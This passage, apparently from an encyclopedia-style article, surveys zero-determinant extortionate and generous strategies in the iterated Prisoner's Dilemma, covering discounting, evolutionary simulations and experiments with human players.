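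Player 1 can still enforce the threefold surplus by defecting in the first round and dividing all four probabilities by δ, as long as none of the results exceeds 1. For δ = 0.9, the strategy becomes about (0.94, 0.56, 0.30, 0), and steady cooperation still gives 41/11 and 21/11. The strategy (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), which enforces the same relation without discounting, allows the lowest discount factor, 9/13 or about 0.69. A longer memory would not help, because Dimou and McAvoy prove that if any strategy can enforce a given relation, so can one that uses only the opponent's last action and the player's own last probabilities. They also show how to use linear programming to find the lowest discount factor for a given relation.

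### Extortion and generosity in evolving populations

An extortionate strategy does well against opponents who adapt to it but badly against itself. Two extortioners never cooperate after mutual defection, so they eventually defect forever. If players imitate successful strategies, extortioners meet each other more often as they spread.

Hilbe and colleagues' 2012 paper simulates populations in which random memory-one strategies appear one at a time and either take over or die out. Extortion is more common than chance would predict only in very small populations, of up to about ten members, where beating one's opponent matters more than earning a lot. In larger populations, extortioners help cooperation evolve because they can spread among unconditional defectors and then give way to more cooperative strategies. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning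 isn't everything* (2012) likewise finds that zero-determinant strategies evolve into less coercive ones. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) finds cycles in which extortion is a passing phase between selfish and generous strategies.

Extortion can last if the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living in it, because extortioners then never meet each other. In the 2012 simulations, hosts that evolved more slowly than their microbes came to extort them and got more than 90 percent of the surplus on average.

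Generous strategies do better within a single population. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a game in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. They call a strategy robust if no newcomer is more likely to replace it than one with identical payoffs. In a population of 100 under weak selection, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust if the opponent's shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff is at least 51 percent of the generous player's shortfall. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed all memory-one strategies, populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

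These studies mostly assume that mutations are so rare that everyone almost always uses the same strategy. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) drops this assumption. With 100 members and a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000, populations stayed at low payoffs in many Prisoner's Dilemmas. With 1,000 members and a rate of 1 in 100, memory-one strategies reached the highest possible average payoff in all of them. In games where alternation pays more than mutual cooperation, as in the running example, the populations learned to alternate. A memory-one strategy can do this by defecting after (C,D), cooperating after (D,C) and tossing a coin otherwise. Nowak's explanation is that cooperative populations usually collapse when their members drift towards being too lenient, and a diverse population drifts more slowly.

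In the Snowdrift game, where each player's best response is to do the opposite of the other, one round of memory was not always enough, but two rounds were. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* also finds a strategy with two rounds of memory, which outperformed a wide range of others in pairs and spread in mixed populations.

### Extortion against people

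Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program without telling them it was a program. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, the payoffs in euros were a tenth of the usual 3, 0, 5 and 1. The program used one of four strategies, two extortionate and two generous. The strongest extortionate strategy was (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), and the strongest generous one was the generous strategy in the table above.

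The programs controlled the payoffs roughly as the theory predicts, and the extortionate ones earned more than their opponents. But they earned less than the generous programs:

| Program | Program's average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | €0.192 |
| Mildly extortionate | €0.208 |
| Mildly generous | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | €0.237 |

If the students had always cooperated, the strongly extortionate program would have earned about €0.37. But they cooperated in 34 percent of rounds against extortionate programs and 68 percent against generous ones, although the financial incentives to cooperate were similar. Students who withheld cooperation punished the program at their own expense. A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often against the strongly extortionate program lost €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029, close to the three-to-one ratio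 that the strategy imposes.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students had too little time to learn, or resented what they took to be a greedy person. They ran the two strongest strategies with 256 students for 60 or 500 rounds, and told only half of the students that the opponent was a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity only when students played 500 rounds and knew about the computer. In that case it averaged 2.94 points per round, compared with 2.26 for generosity, and 3.13 in the last 60 rounds, which is more than mutual cooperation gives. The two strategies earned about the same over 60 rounds if students knew about the computer, and generosity earned more at both lengths if they didn't. So people do learn the reply that Press and Dyson predicted, but mainly when they have no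 reason to take the unfairness personally.

Results are also mixed when people do the extorting. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners earned more than their partners but less than generous players, unless a €10 bonus for outcompeting the partner made up the difference. The extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners punished them. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, find that people try to extort but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts only led to a breakdown of cooperation.

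Unequal power helps extortioners. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 players in the stronger role behaved extortionately. They earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1, while the other 16 players and their partners earned 22.1.
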